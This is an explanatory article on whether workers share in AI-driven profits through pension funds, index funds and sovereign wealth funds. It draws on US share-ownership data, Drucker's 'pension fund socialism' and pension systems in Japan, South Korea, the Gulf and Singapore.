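# Pension funds, index funds and sovereign wealth funds as ways of sharing the returns from AI

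## How do AI profits reach a worker through a pension or an index fund?

Pension funds, index funds and sovereign wealth funds pool many people's money and invest much of it in company shares. A pension fund invests to pay retirement incomes. An index fund holds every company on a published list, usually in proportion to market value. A sovereign wealth fund belongs to a state, which invests on behalf of its public. Many millions of workers own small stakes through these funds in the companies that build artificial intelligence or supply its hardware, often without knowing which ones. These stakes matter to the debate over AI and jobs because AI may raise profits while lowering wages, and profits go to shareholders.

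### Wages, profits and ownership

Economists divide a country's income into two parts. The labour share goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share goes to the owners of companies, property and other assets.

If national income stays at 100 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, wages fall by 10 and owners' income rises by 10. A household that earns 1% of all wages loses 0.1 and would need to own 1% of the country's capital to get that back. A household with wages and no assets loses a sixth of its income. If AI also raises national income to 120, total wages stay at 60 even with a labour share of 50%, though they don't necessarily go to the same workers.

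The capital share of income includes much more than the profits of AI companies. It also covers rents and the profits of family businesses and of firms that only use AI. A worker who holds shares in every AI developer can therefore still miss much of the income that has moved from wages to capital.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a portion of a company's ownership, or equity, with a claim on the profits left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Profit can reach shareholders in three ways. The company can pay a dividend, which is cash for each share. It can buy back some of its own shares and cancel them, so that each remaining share has a claim on a larger portion of later profits. (If a company with 100 shares earns $100 a year and buys back five, profit per share rises from $1 to about $1.05.) Or it can keep the money and invest it, in which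 case shareholders gain only if the share price rises.

NVIDIA, which designs the processors that run many of the world's AI systems, reported a pre-tax profit of $71.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Use of the profit | $ billion | Cents per dollar of pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Dividends | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Buybacks | 19.7 | 27.6 |
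| Kept in the company | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The 47 cents in the last row are profit that NVIDIA kept, which is not the same as cash. About 11 of those cents correspond to gains on shares that NVIDIA holds in other companies. Customers also owed NVIDIA $22.3 billion more than three months earlier. NVIDIA's operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash, a little less than the $25.8 billion it spent on dividends and buybacks, and it borrowed $24.9 billion in the same quarter. For a shareholder, the profit that NVIDIA kept is worth whatever it adds to the share price.

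Little of a company's AI profit may reach a worker through a fund, at least for a while. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion after tax in one quarter, about twice as much as a year before. Yet MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reports that by 20 November the shares stood more than 47% below their early October peak. The chief executive had resigned, the board was investigating his conduct, and investors had already begun to doubt how long demand for AI would last. In seven trading days the company lost about $1.16 trillion in market value, roughly 190 times its quarterly dividend.

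Share prices also rise before profits do, because buyers pay for the earnings they expect over many years. Much of the gain therefore goes to people who owned the shares before expectations rose. A worker who starts saving now buys at a price that already reflects much optimism about AI, and earns unusually high returns only if profits exceed market expectations.

### How an index fund sets its weights

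An index fund makes no judgement about any of this. It copies a list, and the publisher of the list sets each company's weight by a formula. Under the rules in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Float Adjustment Methodology* (2026), which apply to the S&P 500 list of large American companies among others, the calculation amounts to this:

weight = (share price × number of shares × float factor) ÷ (the same product added up over every company in the index)

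The float factor is the fraction of a company's shares that outsiders can buy, known as the free float. S&P generally leaves out the stakes of founders, directors, venture capital firms, governments and sovereign wealth funds once any such holding reaches 5%. It counts the holdings of pension funds and ordinary investment funds as float. If directors own 3% of a company and other long-term strategic holders own 20%, the factor is 0.77.

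When a company has just listed, S&P normally bases its initial index weight on the shares offered for sale. A new company worth $1 trillion that sold a tenth of its shares would be weighted as if it were worth $100 billion. If index funds owned 20% of every company's freely traded shares, they would own 20% of a company whose shares all trade freely but only 2% of the new one, and its founders and early backers would keep most of its profits.

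A saver with $10,000 in an index fund where one AI company has a weight of 5% has $500 in that company. If the company's shares double and nothing else changes, the saver gains 5%, and if they halve, the saver loses 2.5%. The fund doesn't need to trade, because the weight moves with the share price. S&P Dow Jones Indices also offers capped indexes, which limit the weight of any one company and so limit the gain if its shares rise sharply.

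### Who gains in each kind of fund

The same rise in share prices can enrich quite different people, depending on the promise that the fund has made.

In a defined-contribution pension, such as a US 401(k), the worker and often the employer pay into an investment account. Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024), in *Who's Left to Tax?*, describe the employee as the owner of the account and say that its final value depends on the contributions and the returns. Individual retirement accounts (IRAs) work in much the same way, but without an employer. In both, the account holder gains when shares rise and loses when they fall.

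A defined-benefit pension promises a set income, usually based on years of work and earnings. The investments help pay for that income but do not change its size. Suppose a school system owes its teachers pensions worth $100 million in today's money and its fund holds $90 million. Taxpayers have to cover the other $10 million over the coming years. If rising share prices bring the fund to $100 million, taxpayers no longer have a shortfall to cover, and if the fund falls to $80 million, the shortfall doubles to $20 million. The teachers' pensions are the same in both cases. At a private company, the shareholders gain or lose instead of taxpayers.

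The beneficial owner of a share is the person who receives its gains, as opposed to the institution that holds and votes it. Rosenthal and Mucciolo note that governments must pay the pensions they have promised however the stock performs, so one could treat taxpayers as the beneficial owners of the stock in public defined-benefit plans. Government plans held about three quarters of the stock in American defined-benefit plans in 2022, so this is the usual case there. Workers can still benefit, because some plans raise pensions or lower workers' contributions when investments do well, and any worker is safer in a well-funded plan than in one that may have to cut benefits.

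A sovereign wealth fund's gains belong to the state, and usually no individual has a claim on them. A law or a legislature sets the payout rate, the percentage of the fund's value that the state spends each year. Norway's government puts the money into its budget, while Alaska's sends part of it to residents in cash. An unemployed person with no savings can benefit from either arrangement, but not from a 401(k).

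### One dollar of profit and three people

Suppose a saver has a 401(k) in an index fund, a teacher has a promised pension, and a third person is a citizen of a country with a sovereign wealth fund. Each one's fund holds just enough NVIDIA shares to account for one dollar of the pre-tax profit in the table.

NVIDIA paid 16.5 cents of each dollar of pre-tax profit in tax. That money reaches the public through government budgets, mainly in the countries where NVIDIA pays tax, whether or not people own shares. The remaining 83.5 cents belong to shareholders, but only the 8.5 cents paid as dividends reach them as cash without anyone selling shares. The 27.6 cents spent on buybacks give a fund cash if it sells shares and a larger percentage of the company if it does not. How much a fund gains from the 47.4 cents that NVIDIA kept depends on the share price.

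The saver's fund manager deducts a usually small fee and reinvests the dividend. The US government does not tax income inside the account. The saver then faces a long wait, because the account is meant to pay for retirement and the rules discourage earlier withdrawals. Withdrawals from a traditional account count as taxable income. The saver eventually gets most of the market value of the 83.5 cents, but bears the whole loss if the market crashes in the month before retirement.

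The teacher's fund receives the same dividend and the same rise or fall in price, also free of tax, but the teacher's pension does not change. A gain instead reduces what the state must contribute, though this takes time because many public plans average their investment results over several years before they change contributions. The state can then lower taxes, spend more on schools or fill a gap elsewhere in its budget, and the teacher shares in that benefit as one of millions of taxpayers.

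Profits that reach citizens through a foreign sovereign wealth fund are first subject to US tax rules for foreign investors. Rosenthal and Mucciolo explain that US law sets a 30% tax on these investors' dividends, which treaties often reduce to 15% for small holdings, and generally doesn't tax their capital gains. Foreign governments are broadly exempt from tax on income from shares, so a sovereign fund may lose nothing at this point. The fund's payout rule causes a larger delay, because it deliberately spreads spending over many years. If the dollar has added the full 83.5 cents to the fund and the payout rate is 3%, the government can spend about 2.5 cents in the first year. The rest stays invested and supports similar payments later. Politicians then choose between public services, lower taxes and cash, and spread the benefit over the whole population.

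A dollar of AI profit becomes a retirement asset for the saver, a smaller public bill for the teacher's pension, and a few cents a year of public money for the citizen. None of the three people gets anything close to a replacement for this month's wages.

### Drucker's "pension fund socialism"

The idea that workers might come to own industry through pension funds is half a century old. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker published *The Unseen Revolution: How Pension Fund Socialism Came to America*, reissued in 1996 as *The Pension Fund Revolution*. Drucker traced the change to the pension fund that General Motors set up in 1950. By his figures, pension funds already owned about 30% of American business and would own more than half by 1985. He held that the only rigorous definition of socialism was "ownership of the means of production by the workers", by which the United States had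 become socialist without nationalising anything.

Drucker opposed the lawyer Louis Kelso's proposal that workers hold shares in their own employer, because a worker whose company failed would lose both job and savings. By similar reasoning, someone who loses a job to automation is better off with a stake in the company that sold the software than in the one that cut the job, or at least with a stake in both.

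Reviewers questioned what the workers had actually acquired. Kirkus Reviews described them as people "not of property, but of expectations". Bruce-Briggs objected in *The New Investors* that employees had a fixed claim on the funds, much like an annuity, and that the arrangement gave them no control. The socialism Drucker described could as easily be another form of property under capitalism. Drucker conceded that its arrival had so far done very little to change American institutions, politics or the structure of power.

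Drucker had argued that pension funds behaved as investors and not as owners, which left managers accountable to no one. In *Pension Fund Socialism*, the economist Jean-Luc Migué replied that the funds had the same legal rights as any other shareholder to claim profits and sell their shares. Workers in Yugoslavia's self-managed firms also had a claim on profits, but they could not sell it or take it with them when they left. Migué thought that the threat of sale disciplined managers, and that large funds with expert staff had more reason to monitor managers than 25 million individual shareholders did. He concluded that American capitalism had not fundamentally changed.

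Wilson Quarterly's *Pension Fund Socialism* summarised a 1996 article by Richard Minns, a former public investment official in London, who complained that workers now owned the means of production through funds worth $10 trillion worldwide but still did not control them. Drucker had by then become more hopeful. Fifteen years after his book, he reported in *The Governance of Corporations* that the public employees' funds, the largest and fastest-growing of all, were no longer content to be passive.

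Bruce-Briggs's remark about the fixed claim seems the most damaging of these objections on the question of who receives AI profits, since a worker with a fixed claim gets none of the gain. But it applies to less of the stock in American retirement plans than it once did. Defined-benefit plans held more than 70% of that stock in 1965 and only about 25% in 2022, by Rosenthal and Mucciolo's count, as 401(k)s and IRAs took over. A worker with one of these accounts is closer to the owner Drucker had in mind than the pensioner of 1976 was, but shares in the profits only in proportion to their savings.

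## Who owns the shares of American companies?

American households owned $74.03 trillion in shares on 30 June 2026, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (Ehsan, 2026). They held $52.12 trillion directly and $21.91 trillion through pensions, life insurers and similar vehicles. The direct holdings were 42.1% of the market, the highest percentage since 1998.

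That 42.1% is easy to misread because the Fed calculates it by subtraction. The Fed assigns shares to 17 kinds of business, government and foreign holder, then counts the rest as belonging to a "household sector". This sector includes ordinary brokerage accounts, but also IRAs, charities, university endowments and American hedge funds. The Fed counts mutual funds as separate holders, even though other people own them. To learn who gets the profits, one has to break these categories down.

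### From the Fed's categories to the owners

Rosenthal and Mucciolo did this for every year from 1965 to 2022. They wanted to know how much stock the US government can still tax, so they sorted shareholders by tax status. Their method has four steps.

1. They remove the shares that one company holds in another, since the first company's shareholders already own that stake. They also divide the household remainder into taxable accounts, IRAs, college savings plans and nonprofits.
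2. They look through investment funds to the people and institutions behind them. Funds held $17.0 trillion of stock in 2022. The Fed publishes a breakdown of who owns mutual funds, but none for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Rosenthal and Mucciolo assume that both have the same mix of owners.
3. They subtract the shares of foreign companies, about 28% of what Americans held, and assume that each type of American holder had the same 28%. They then add foreign direct investment, meaning stakes of 10% or more that foreigners hold in American businesses. The Fed lists these in a separate table, where they are easy to miss. The result covers all American equity, apart from companies that pay no corporate tax themselves.
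4. To isolate listed shares, they take direct investment out again, along with the shares of private companies.

| Holder in 2022 | All equity | Listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 42% | 32% |
| American retirement accounts | 27% | 34% |
| Americans' taxable accounts | 27% | 28% |
| Nonprofits, governments and others | 4% | 6% |

Foreigners own a larger percentage of all equity than of listed shares because many of them own whole companies. For example, the American business of Siemens, the German engineering group, has no listed shares of its own, and its profits go to the parent. The right-hand column better shows who receives the profits of a listed company such as NVIDIA.

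Some of the assumptions are crude, though the errors that Rosenthal and Mucciolo could estimate are small. For example, the Fed counts foreign hedge funds and private equity funds as foreign owners, even though Americans own part of them. Correcting for that would move about 1% of listed shares, and 2% of all equity, from foreign to American owners. The assumption about ETFs is harder to check.

### What has changed since 1965

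In 1965, Americans' taxable accounts held 79% of all equity and 81% of listed shares, while retirement accounts held 7% of each. An extra dollar of profit therefore went mostly to people who had bought shares with their own taxed savings.

Foreigners and retirement savers have since taken over most of that share. Foreigners owned 16% of all equity in 1986, 31% in 2007 and 42% in 2022, and their share of listed stock rose from 8% to 32% between 1986 and 2022. Rosenthal and Mucciolo attribute the growth largely to the favourable tax treatment of foreign investors. They also cite a 2023 finding by Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri that rising company values had left a representative American household considerably worse off, because foreigners own so much of the stock. If AI raises companies' profits at the expense of American wages, a large part of the gain will therefore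 go abroad.

Within retirement saving, defined-benefit plans held 22% of all equity at their peak in 1985, but only 7% by 2022. Defined-contribution plans such as 401(k)s have held around 7% for four decades. IRAs grew from almost nothing to 11%, mostly because people who changed jobs or retired moved large balances out of their employer's plan. The three add up to 25%, a little short of the 27% in the table. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and the table's figure may also include annuities.

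These estimates stop at the end of 2022, and share prices have risen a great deal since. Foreigners' portfolio holdings of American shares, which exclude direct investment, rose from $10.8 trillion at the end of 2022 to $20.4 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Rest of the World; U.S. Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*. Most of the increase seems to come from higher prices, so the foreign share of the market has probably not changed much. 2022 was a poor year for shares and so a low starting point. Measured from the end of 2021, foreign holdings grew by 47%, while a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 43%. The share held by the Fed's household sector rose from 35.7% of the market in early 2020 to 42.1% in June 2026, so the 2022 split may now slightly understate what Americans own in brokerage accounts and IRAs.

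### Shares by household wealth

People with very different amounts of wealth hold taxable accounts. The Fed combines two sources to divide household assets by wealth, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The national accounts provide a quarterly total for each kind of asset. The Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Fed carries out every three years, provides the proportion owned by richer and poorer families. The Fed interpolates between surveys and projects forward from the most recent one.

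In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households owned 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The bottom half owned 0.6%. Stock is much more concentrated than wealth in general. The top 1% hold 32.5% of all household wealth and the bottom half 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Poorer families hold most of their wealth in assets other than stock.

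In late 2025, the Fed estimated that the top 1% held $28.3 trillion in shares, including $13.3 trillion held by the top 0.1%. The next 9% held $20.9 trillion. The richest tenth therefore had about 87% of the total, according to the Fed figure quoted in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. The bottom half had 1.1%.

| Households, by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds | Average holding, where 1 is an equal split |
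|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 23.5% | 235 |
| Next 0.9% | 26.5% | 29 |
| Next 9% | 37% | 4 |
| Next 40% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Bottom half | 1% | 0.02 |

The average household in the top 0.1% owned about 235 times what it would have under an equal split, and the average household in the bottom half owned about a fiftieth of what it would have.

The figure for the bottom half may be unreliable. It fell from 1.1% for the first quarter, in the June 2026 release, to 0.6% for the second quarter, in the September release. It had been 1.1% for most of the previous year. Share prices rose strongly in the second quarter, and poorer households are unlikely to have sold nearly half of their shares, so a change in the Fed's estimates seems a more likely cause. Announcements on the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page show earlier changes of this kind. An update in June 2023 lowered the recent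 wealth of poorer groups, and in March 2024 the Fed corrected an error that had affected equities. The September release came out about three weeks before the 2025 survey, so it probably still projects forward from 2022.

*The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) compares the top 1% with the bottom half. Because the bottom half's share is so small, a slight difference in it changes the ratio a lot. If the share is 1.1%, the ratio is about 45 rather than 88. At either ratio, the bottom half owns almost nothing in this category.

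The category also includes shares in private companies, which few ordinary families own, so ownership of listed shares is probably somewhat less concentrated than the table suggests.

### Where pensions and IRAs fit

These statistics leave out some of workers' retirement savings, so the common objection that they ignore those savings is partly right. The Fed counts 401(k) balances and promised pensions separately, as pension entitlements. Its list of what that category includes has no entry for IRAs. Shares and mutual funds held in IRAs are instead counted under equities and mutual funds, so the richest tenth's 87% share already accounts for them.

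This matters because IRAs have become so large. They held more than $18 trillion in assets of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to *The United States at 250* by ICI, the trade association of the American fund industry. PLANSPONSOR's *ICI Fact Book Names 2025 Market Milestones* reports that IRAs and defined-contribution plans together held $33.4 trillion, so IRAs made up more than half. When a retiring worker moves $500,000 of stock funds from a 401(k) to an IRA, the money shifts from the pension category to the equities category, although the worker is no richer and owns much the same companies. Trends in either category can partly reflect such transfers.

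Axios applies the richest tenth's 87% share to all household stock wealth, which was $67.77 trillion at the end of 2025. The Fed's dollar figures don't support that, because the richest tenth's $49 trillion is 87% of about $57 trillion, roughly the size of the equities and mutual funds category alone. Their share would be smaller if the measure included the stock in 401(k)s and other pension plans.

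Pension entitlements are much less concentrated at the very top than equities and mutual funds. Households in the top 1% but outside the top 0.1% own 26.5% of equities and mutual funds, but they had 10.6% of defined-contribution entitlements and 5.0% of defined-benefit entitlements in early 2026. The top 0.1% had only 1.6% of defined-benefit entitlements, which brings the top 1%'s share to 6.6%. Legal limits help to explain the difference. In 2024, according to Rosenthal and Mucciolo, a worker under 50 and an employer could together put at most $69,000 into a defined-contribution plan, and a defined-benefit plan could pay a retiree at most $275,000 a year. Brokerage accounts and founders' stakes in companies have no such limits.

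As claims on profits the two kinds of entitlement still differ, since a rise in share prices normally adds only to the defined-contribution kind.

### How many families own any shares

About 56% of American families owned shares in some form in 2025, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19.0% owned shares of individual companies directly, down from 21.0% in 2022 but still well above the 15.2% of 2019. These figures come from Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026), which draws on the latest Survey of Consumer Finances, published in October in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

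Among the families with direct holdings, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300. A few very large portfolios can raise the mean far above the median, which is the holding of the family in the middle. Net worth is similarly skewed, with a median of $215,900 and a mean of $1,241,500 per family in 2025, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026).

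The $30,000 figure covers only owners. Since 81% of families own no individual shares, the median direct holding across all families is zero. Even including funds and retirement accounts, 44% of families own no stock. The median family ranks just 6 percentage points above that group, so it owns some stock, but not much. Close to nine in ten stock-owning families own more.

Other counts of ownership are higher because they include households that may not own shares. ICI reports that 74% of households have tax-advantaged retirement savings, but a family can keep those savings in bonds or cash.

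Most households own stock, but a tenth of households own most of the stock. A family with $500 in a 401(k) counts as a stock owner just as a family with $50 million does. According to figures from the 2019 survey in Rosenthal and Burke's *Who Owns US Stock?*, 94% of households in the richest tenth owned stock, and the owners had an average of $1.7 million. In the bottom half, 31% owned stock, with an average of about $11,000.

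In a typical group of 100 American households, 50 are in the bottom half and 10 are in the richest tenth. On those figures, about 25 of these 60 households own stock. Most of the owners, 15 or 16, are in the bottom half, and together they hold around $170,000 of stock. The nine or so owners in the richest tenth hold about $16 million, or 99% of the stock owned by the 60 households. These figures include retirement accounts such as 401(k)s.

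Older Americans also own more shares than younger ones. According to early 2026 figures from The Motley Fool, an investment website, baby boomers, who are mostly in or near retirement, own 54% of household equities, compared with 22% for Generation X and 9% for millennials. Only 36% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, had stock in a retirement account in 2025. Some of this gap would be expected in any economy, because older people have had longer to save. But it means that the workers with the most years of wages ahead of them own the fewest shares.

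### Dividing $100 of profit

How would $100 of profit from listed American companies divide among all these owners? The calculation needs several assumptions.

- The $100 is profit after corporate tax, and all of it belongs to shareholders in proportion to their shares, whether the companies pay it out or keep it.
- Ownership by type of holder is the same as in 2022.
- Retirement accounts split their listed shares in the ratio 7 to 7 to 11 between defined-benefit plans, defined-contribution plans and IRAs, as they do for all equity.
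- Every wealth group's portion of the stock in taxable accounts and IRAs matches its portion of equities and mutual funds in late 2025.
- Within each kind of pension, richer and poorer members have the same percentage of their entitlement in stock.

| Holder | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 32.00 |
| Americans' taxable accounts | 28.00 |
| IRAs | 15.00 |
| Defined-contribution plans | 9.50 |
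| Defined-benefit plans | 9.50 |
| Nonprofits, governments and others | 6.00 |

Taxable accounts and IRAs together receive $43. Of that, the top 0.1% of households get $10.10, the next 0.9% get $11.40, the next 9% get $15.90, the next 40% get $5.10, and the bottom half gets 50 cents. The September estimate puts the bottom half's share at 0.6%, which would give it about 26 cents.

The $9.50 in defined-contribution plans is spread more widely. About $1 of it goes to the households between the top 0.1% and the top 1%. If the rest of the richest tenth had no 401(k)s, the bottom nine tenths would get the remaining $8.50, which would raise their total from $5.60 to about $14. The true figure is lower because many well-paid professionals in the richest tenth have large accounts.

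Of the $9.50 in defined-benefit plans, roughly $7.10 is in government plans, where it reduces what taxpayers must contribute, and $2.40 is in private plans, where it reduces what employers must contribute. Some readers may prefer to count the plan members as the owners. Crediting the bottom 90% with all of these entitlements except the top 1%'s share adds another $8.90, for a total of $23.

The assumption about taxable accounts and IRAs probably overstates the share going to the rich, because the Fed's category includes private companies. If private companies made up a fifth of that category and all belonged to the richest tenth, the bottom nine tenths would get about $7 of the $43 instead of $5.60. Their total would then be a little over $24, even with all the uncertain pension money counted as theirs, compared with $32 for foreign investors.

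## What do workers outside the United States own?

Foreign investors own about a third of the shares of listed American companies, so part of the profit from American AI already goes abroad. Most of the world's workers get little of it. AI software can replace a bookkeeper in Munich or a call-centre worker in Manila as easily as a worker in Ohio. Workers in Germany or the Philippines then lose the wages, while an American company makes the profit and the United States collects much of the corporate tax on it. Owning shares is one of the few ways people in other countries can get some of that profit.

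Pensions are the most common way for workers to own shares, but most pension money is in the United States. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study 2026* (2026) reports $68.3 trillion of pension assets in 22 countries, 65.8% of them in the United States. The institute estimates that all other countries together hold $3 trillion to $6 trillion.

### Pension savings in three groups of countries

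Some countries save for pensions in advance and invest the money. Others mainly pay today's pensioners from today's taxes and contributions (pay-as-you-go). In a third group, most workers have no pension. The asset figures below are for the end of 2024 and come from the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2025* (2025). So do most of the coverage figures, though some date back to 2019 or 2020. The coverage figures for India and Indonesia come from Pension Policy International's *PH leads region in pension coverage, but long-term viability questioned*.

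| Country | Assets of pension plans, % of GDP | Public pension reserve, % of GDP | Working-age people covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 206.4 | none | over 90% |
| Canada | 157.9 | 27.4 | 28% through work, 25% personally |
| Netherlands | 150.9 | none | 97% |
| Australia | 135.1 | 8.6 | 79% |
| France | 12.9 | 7.3 | 28% through work, 15% personally |
| Italy | 11.7 | 5.4 | 27% |
| Germany | 6.4 | 1.1 | 66% (of employees only) |
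| India | 13.5 | no figure | 27% in any scheme |
| Indonesia | 6.5 | 1.8 | 17% in any scheme |

Canada's coverage looks low because the OECD leaves out the Canada Pension Plan, a public scheme to which almost every worker outside Quebec contributes. The plan invests more than half of its reserve in shares.

Australian pension plans had 48.9% of their assets in shares at the end of 2024. In the OECD's ranking of its 38 members by this percentage, Australia comes 7th, Canada 13th, the Netherlands 22nd, Italy 24th, Denmark 28th, France 33rd and Germany 37th. The percentages are understated for some countries, because the OECD does not always know what their investment funds hold. Germany's figure for 2025 was 8.3%, according to preliminary OECD data reported by IPE, a pensions magazine. Multiplying these percentages by the size of the plans puts the shares held by Australian plans at about 66%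 of GDP and those held by German plans at about 0.5%.

To profit from American AI, a plan outside the United States has to invest abroad. According to the OECD's *Pension Markets in Focus 2025*, Dutch and Italian plans had more than 52% of their assets abroad, Canadian plans between 48% and 52%, and Danish plans less than 48%. The comparison does not include Australia, Germany or France. Foreign assets are not necessarily American, or shares, and the OECD notes that European plans tend to invest elsewhere in Europe.

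A large pension system can also miss a boom in share prices. Dutch pension assets shrank by 2.8% in 2025, a good year for shares. According to the OECD, as reported by IPE, Dutch funds lost money on bonds and on contracts that protect them against falling interest rates. But higher interest rates also reduce the amount a fund needs today to pay future pensions, so members were not necessarily worse off. Defined-benefit plans, whose pensions do not automatically rise with share prices, held 97.5% of Dutch pension assets at the end of 2023. The Netherlands is now moving to a system that ties pensions more closely to investment returns. Most Australian pension savings are already in defined-contribution accounts.

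German, French and Italian workers do have pensions, often good ones, but a pay-as-you-go pension is in effect a claim on the wages of future workers. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the contributions that pay for these pensions shrink, and the pensions shrink too unless the government finds the money elsewhere. A German worker could therefore lose pay and later pension income, with almost no shares to offset either loss.

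Germany's 6.4% excludes the occupational pensions that many employers there promise through book reserves. An employer with a book reserve records the pension as a debt in its accounts and need not buy any outside investments to cover it, so the promise gives the worker no stake in AI companies. Italy has tried to build up funded pensions since 2007 by paying severance contributions into a pension plan unless the worker objects. Most workers have objected, and only 14% of working-age Italians are in an occupational plan.

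In the third group, many people work without a formal contract, so no employer pays into a pension for them. The International Labour Organization estimates in its *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* that 3.8 billion people have no social protection of any kind, whether pensions, sickness benefits or unemployment benefits. People who belong to a pension scheme may still own no assets through it. About 55.5% of working-age Filipinos are enrolled in a scheme, but only 9.2% belong to a mandatory plan that holds assets. In China, 48.7% are enrolled in a scheme and 3.3% belong to an occupational plan that holds assets.

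Chile shows that a country does not have to be rich to be in the first group. It requires workers to save in personal accounts, which cover 87.6% of working-age people and hold assets worth 59.3% of GDP, 48% of them abroad. Chilean workers' foreign investments therefore come to about 28% of GDP. Relative to GDP, that is more than four times the OECD's figure for the total assets of German plans.

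### How Japan's and South Korea's reserves invest for a whole workforce

A national pension reserve can give workers a stake in foreign companies even if they have no savings. The government collects contributions for the public pension, pays current pensioners, and invests the rest. The OECD notes that such reserves do not belong to any specific group of individuals. Investment gains help pay later pensions or reduce what later workers and taxpayers must contribute.

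Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) is the largest reserve that invests in shares. At the end of March 2026, it held foreign shares worth ¥74.4 trillion, 24.8% of its total assets, according to GPIF. That is about ¥600,000 for each of Japan's 123 million residents. AI has already added to the value of these holdings. *Japan Pension Fund GPIF Logs 41-T.-Yen Returns in FY 2025* puts the fund's gain on foreign shares at ¥16.6 trillion for the year to March, when AI and semiconductor shares rose sharply worldwide. The fund gained another ¥12.3 trillion on foreign shares from April to June, according to Jiji Press' *GPIF Posts Record Investment Profit of 24 T. Yen in April-June* (2026).

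GPIF lost ¥5.25 trillion overall in the next quarter. Nearly all of the loss came from foreign bonds, as interest rates and the yen rose, according to 日本時事新聞's *GPIF、7〜9月は5兆2533億円の赤字 金利上昇と円高で外国債券が5兆円の損失* (2026). The fund still made a profit on Japanese shares.

South Korea's National Pension Service must disclose the American-listed shares it manages in filings to the US regulator. 13foresight's *2026 Q1 Portfolio Activity*, which compiles these filings, shows that the fund held 51.3 million NVIDIA shares, worth $8.9 billion, and $7.9 billion of Apple shares at the end of March 2026. NVIDIA was the largest reported holding, at 6.8% of the total. The filings may leave out shares that outside managers hold for the fund.

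South Korea has nearly 52 million residents, so the fund owned about one NVIDIA share per resident, worth $174 at the time. NVIDIA has roughly 24 billion shares and earned $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter to July. If the fund kept its holding, its part of those earnings was about $138 million, or $2.70 per resident. NVIDIA paid only about 25 cents of that as a dividend.

A rough estimate for Japan is close to this. If American companies make up 70% of the Japanese reserve's foreign shares, and NVIDIA has the same weight among them as in the Korean filing, the reserve's NVIDIA holding in March was worth about ¥3.5 trillion, or $180 per resident at ¥160 to the dollar. On the same assumptions, its Apple holding was worth about ¥3.1 trillion.

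These stakes matter most to people with no other shares. Voluntary pension plans cover 59% of working-age Japanese, but the public pension also covers the rest. South Korea's workplace and personal plans had only 0.1% of their assets in shares in 2025, so for most Korean workers the national reserve is a much larger stake than those plans. The United States has no equivalent. Its Social Security trust fund held $2.5 trillion at the end of 2024, but the law requires it to invest only in government bonds.

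How investment gains reach workers depends on each country's pension rules. Japan has capped contributions at 18.3% of pay, so a larger reserve mainly supports higher pensions in later decades. In South Korea, higher returns delay the year when the reserve runs out and contributions must rise or pensions must fall. Neither fund pays anything to a 40-year-old who loses a job.

Both the funds' own rules and politics can limit the stake. GPIF aims to keep a quarter of its money in each of domestic shares, foreign shares, domestic bonds and foreign bonds, and allows each to drift by only five or six percentage points. If AI shares rise much faster than everything else, the fund must eventually sell some of its foreign shares. Japan's government also wants large investors, including GPIF, to put more money into Japan, as 张 reports in *股市大涨拉动，日本GPIF一季度收益24.1 万亿日元创纪录*. The head of the fund has replied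 that it manages the money solely for the long-term interests of its beneficiaries. Investing more at home might help Japanese companies, but it would leave Japanese workers with less of the profit from American AI.

### Who benefits from the Gulf and Singaporean funds?

The Gulf states and Singapore own some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. These funds include the Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Qatar investment authorities, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and Singapore's GIC and Temasek. All hold foreign shares, and several also have private stakes in AI developers.

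Gulf citizens get public-sector jobs, free health care and housing support, and pay no income tax on their wages. Their rulers decide how much of this the sovereign wealth funds pay for. Kuwait set up its Future Generations Fund in 1976 to provide for the time after oil, but drew on it heavily to pay for the war and reconstruction after Iraq invaded in 1990. Kuwaiti law restricts what officials may disclose about the country's investments, so citizens cannot check how much those investments depend on AI.

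Singapore's constitution allows the government to spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on its reserves, and the rest stays invested. The portion it spends provides close to a fifth of government revenue. Citizens benefit from lower taxes and better-funded public services.

Singaporean workers also have large retirement savings, in accounts at the Central Provident Fund. The OECD puts the country's pension assets at 82% of GDP. The accounts earn interest at a rate the government guarantees, usually between 2.5% and 4%. The provident fund lends the savings to the government, which pools them with other reserves for GIC to invest. The state adds any gains to the national reserves and bears any losses, so the accounts would earn the same interest even if AI shares doubled.

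Migrant workers have no claim on any of these funds. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population of the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and about 30% of Singapore's residents are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Migrant workers benefit indirectly from good roads, and in the Gulf from untaxed wages and jobs on projects the funds pay for. The Gulf's national pension schemes generally exclude them. Singapore's provident fund does too, and employers of lower-paid migrants there pay the government a levy instead.

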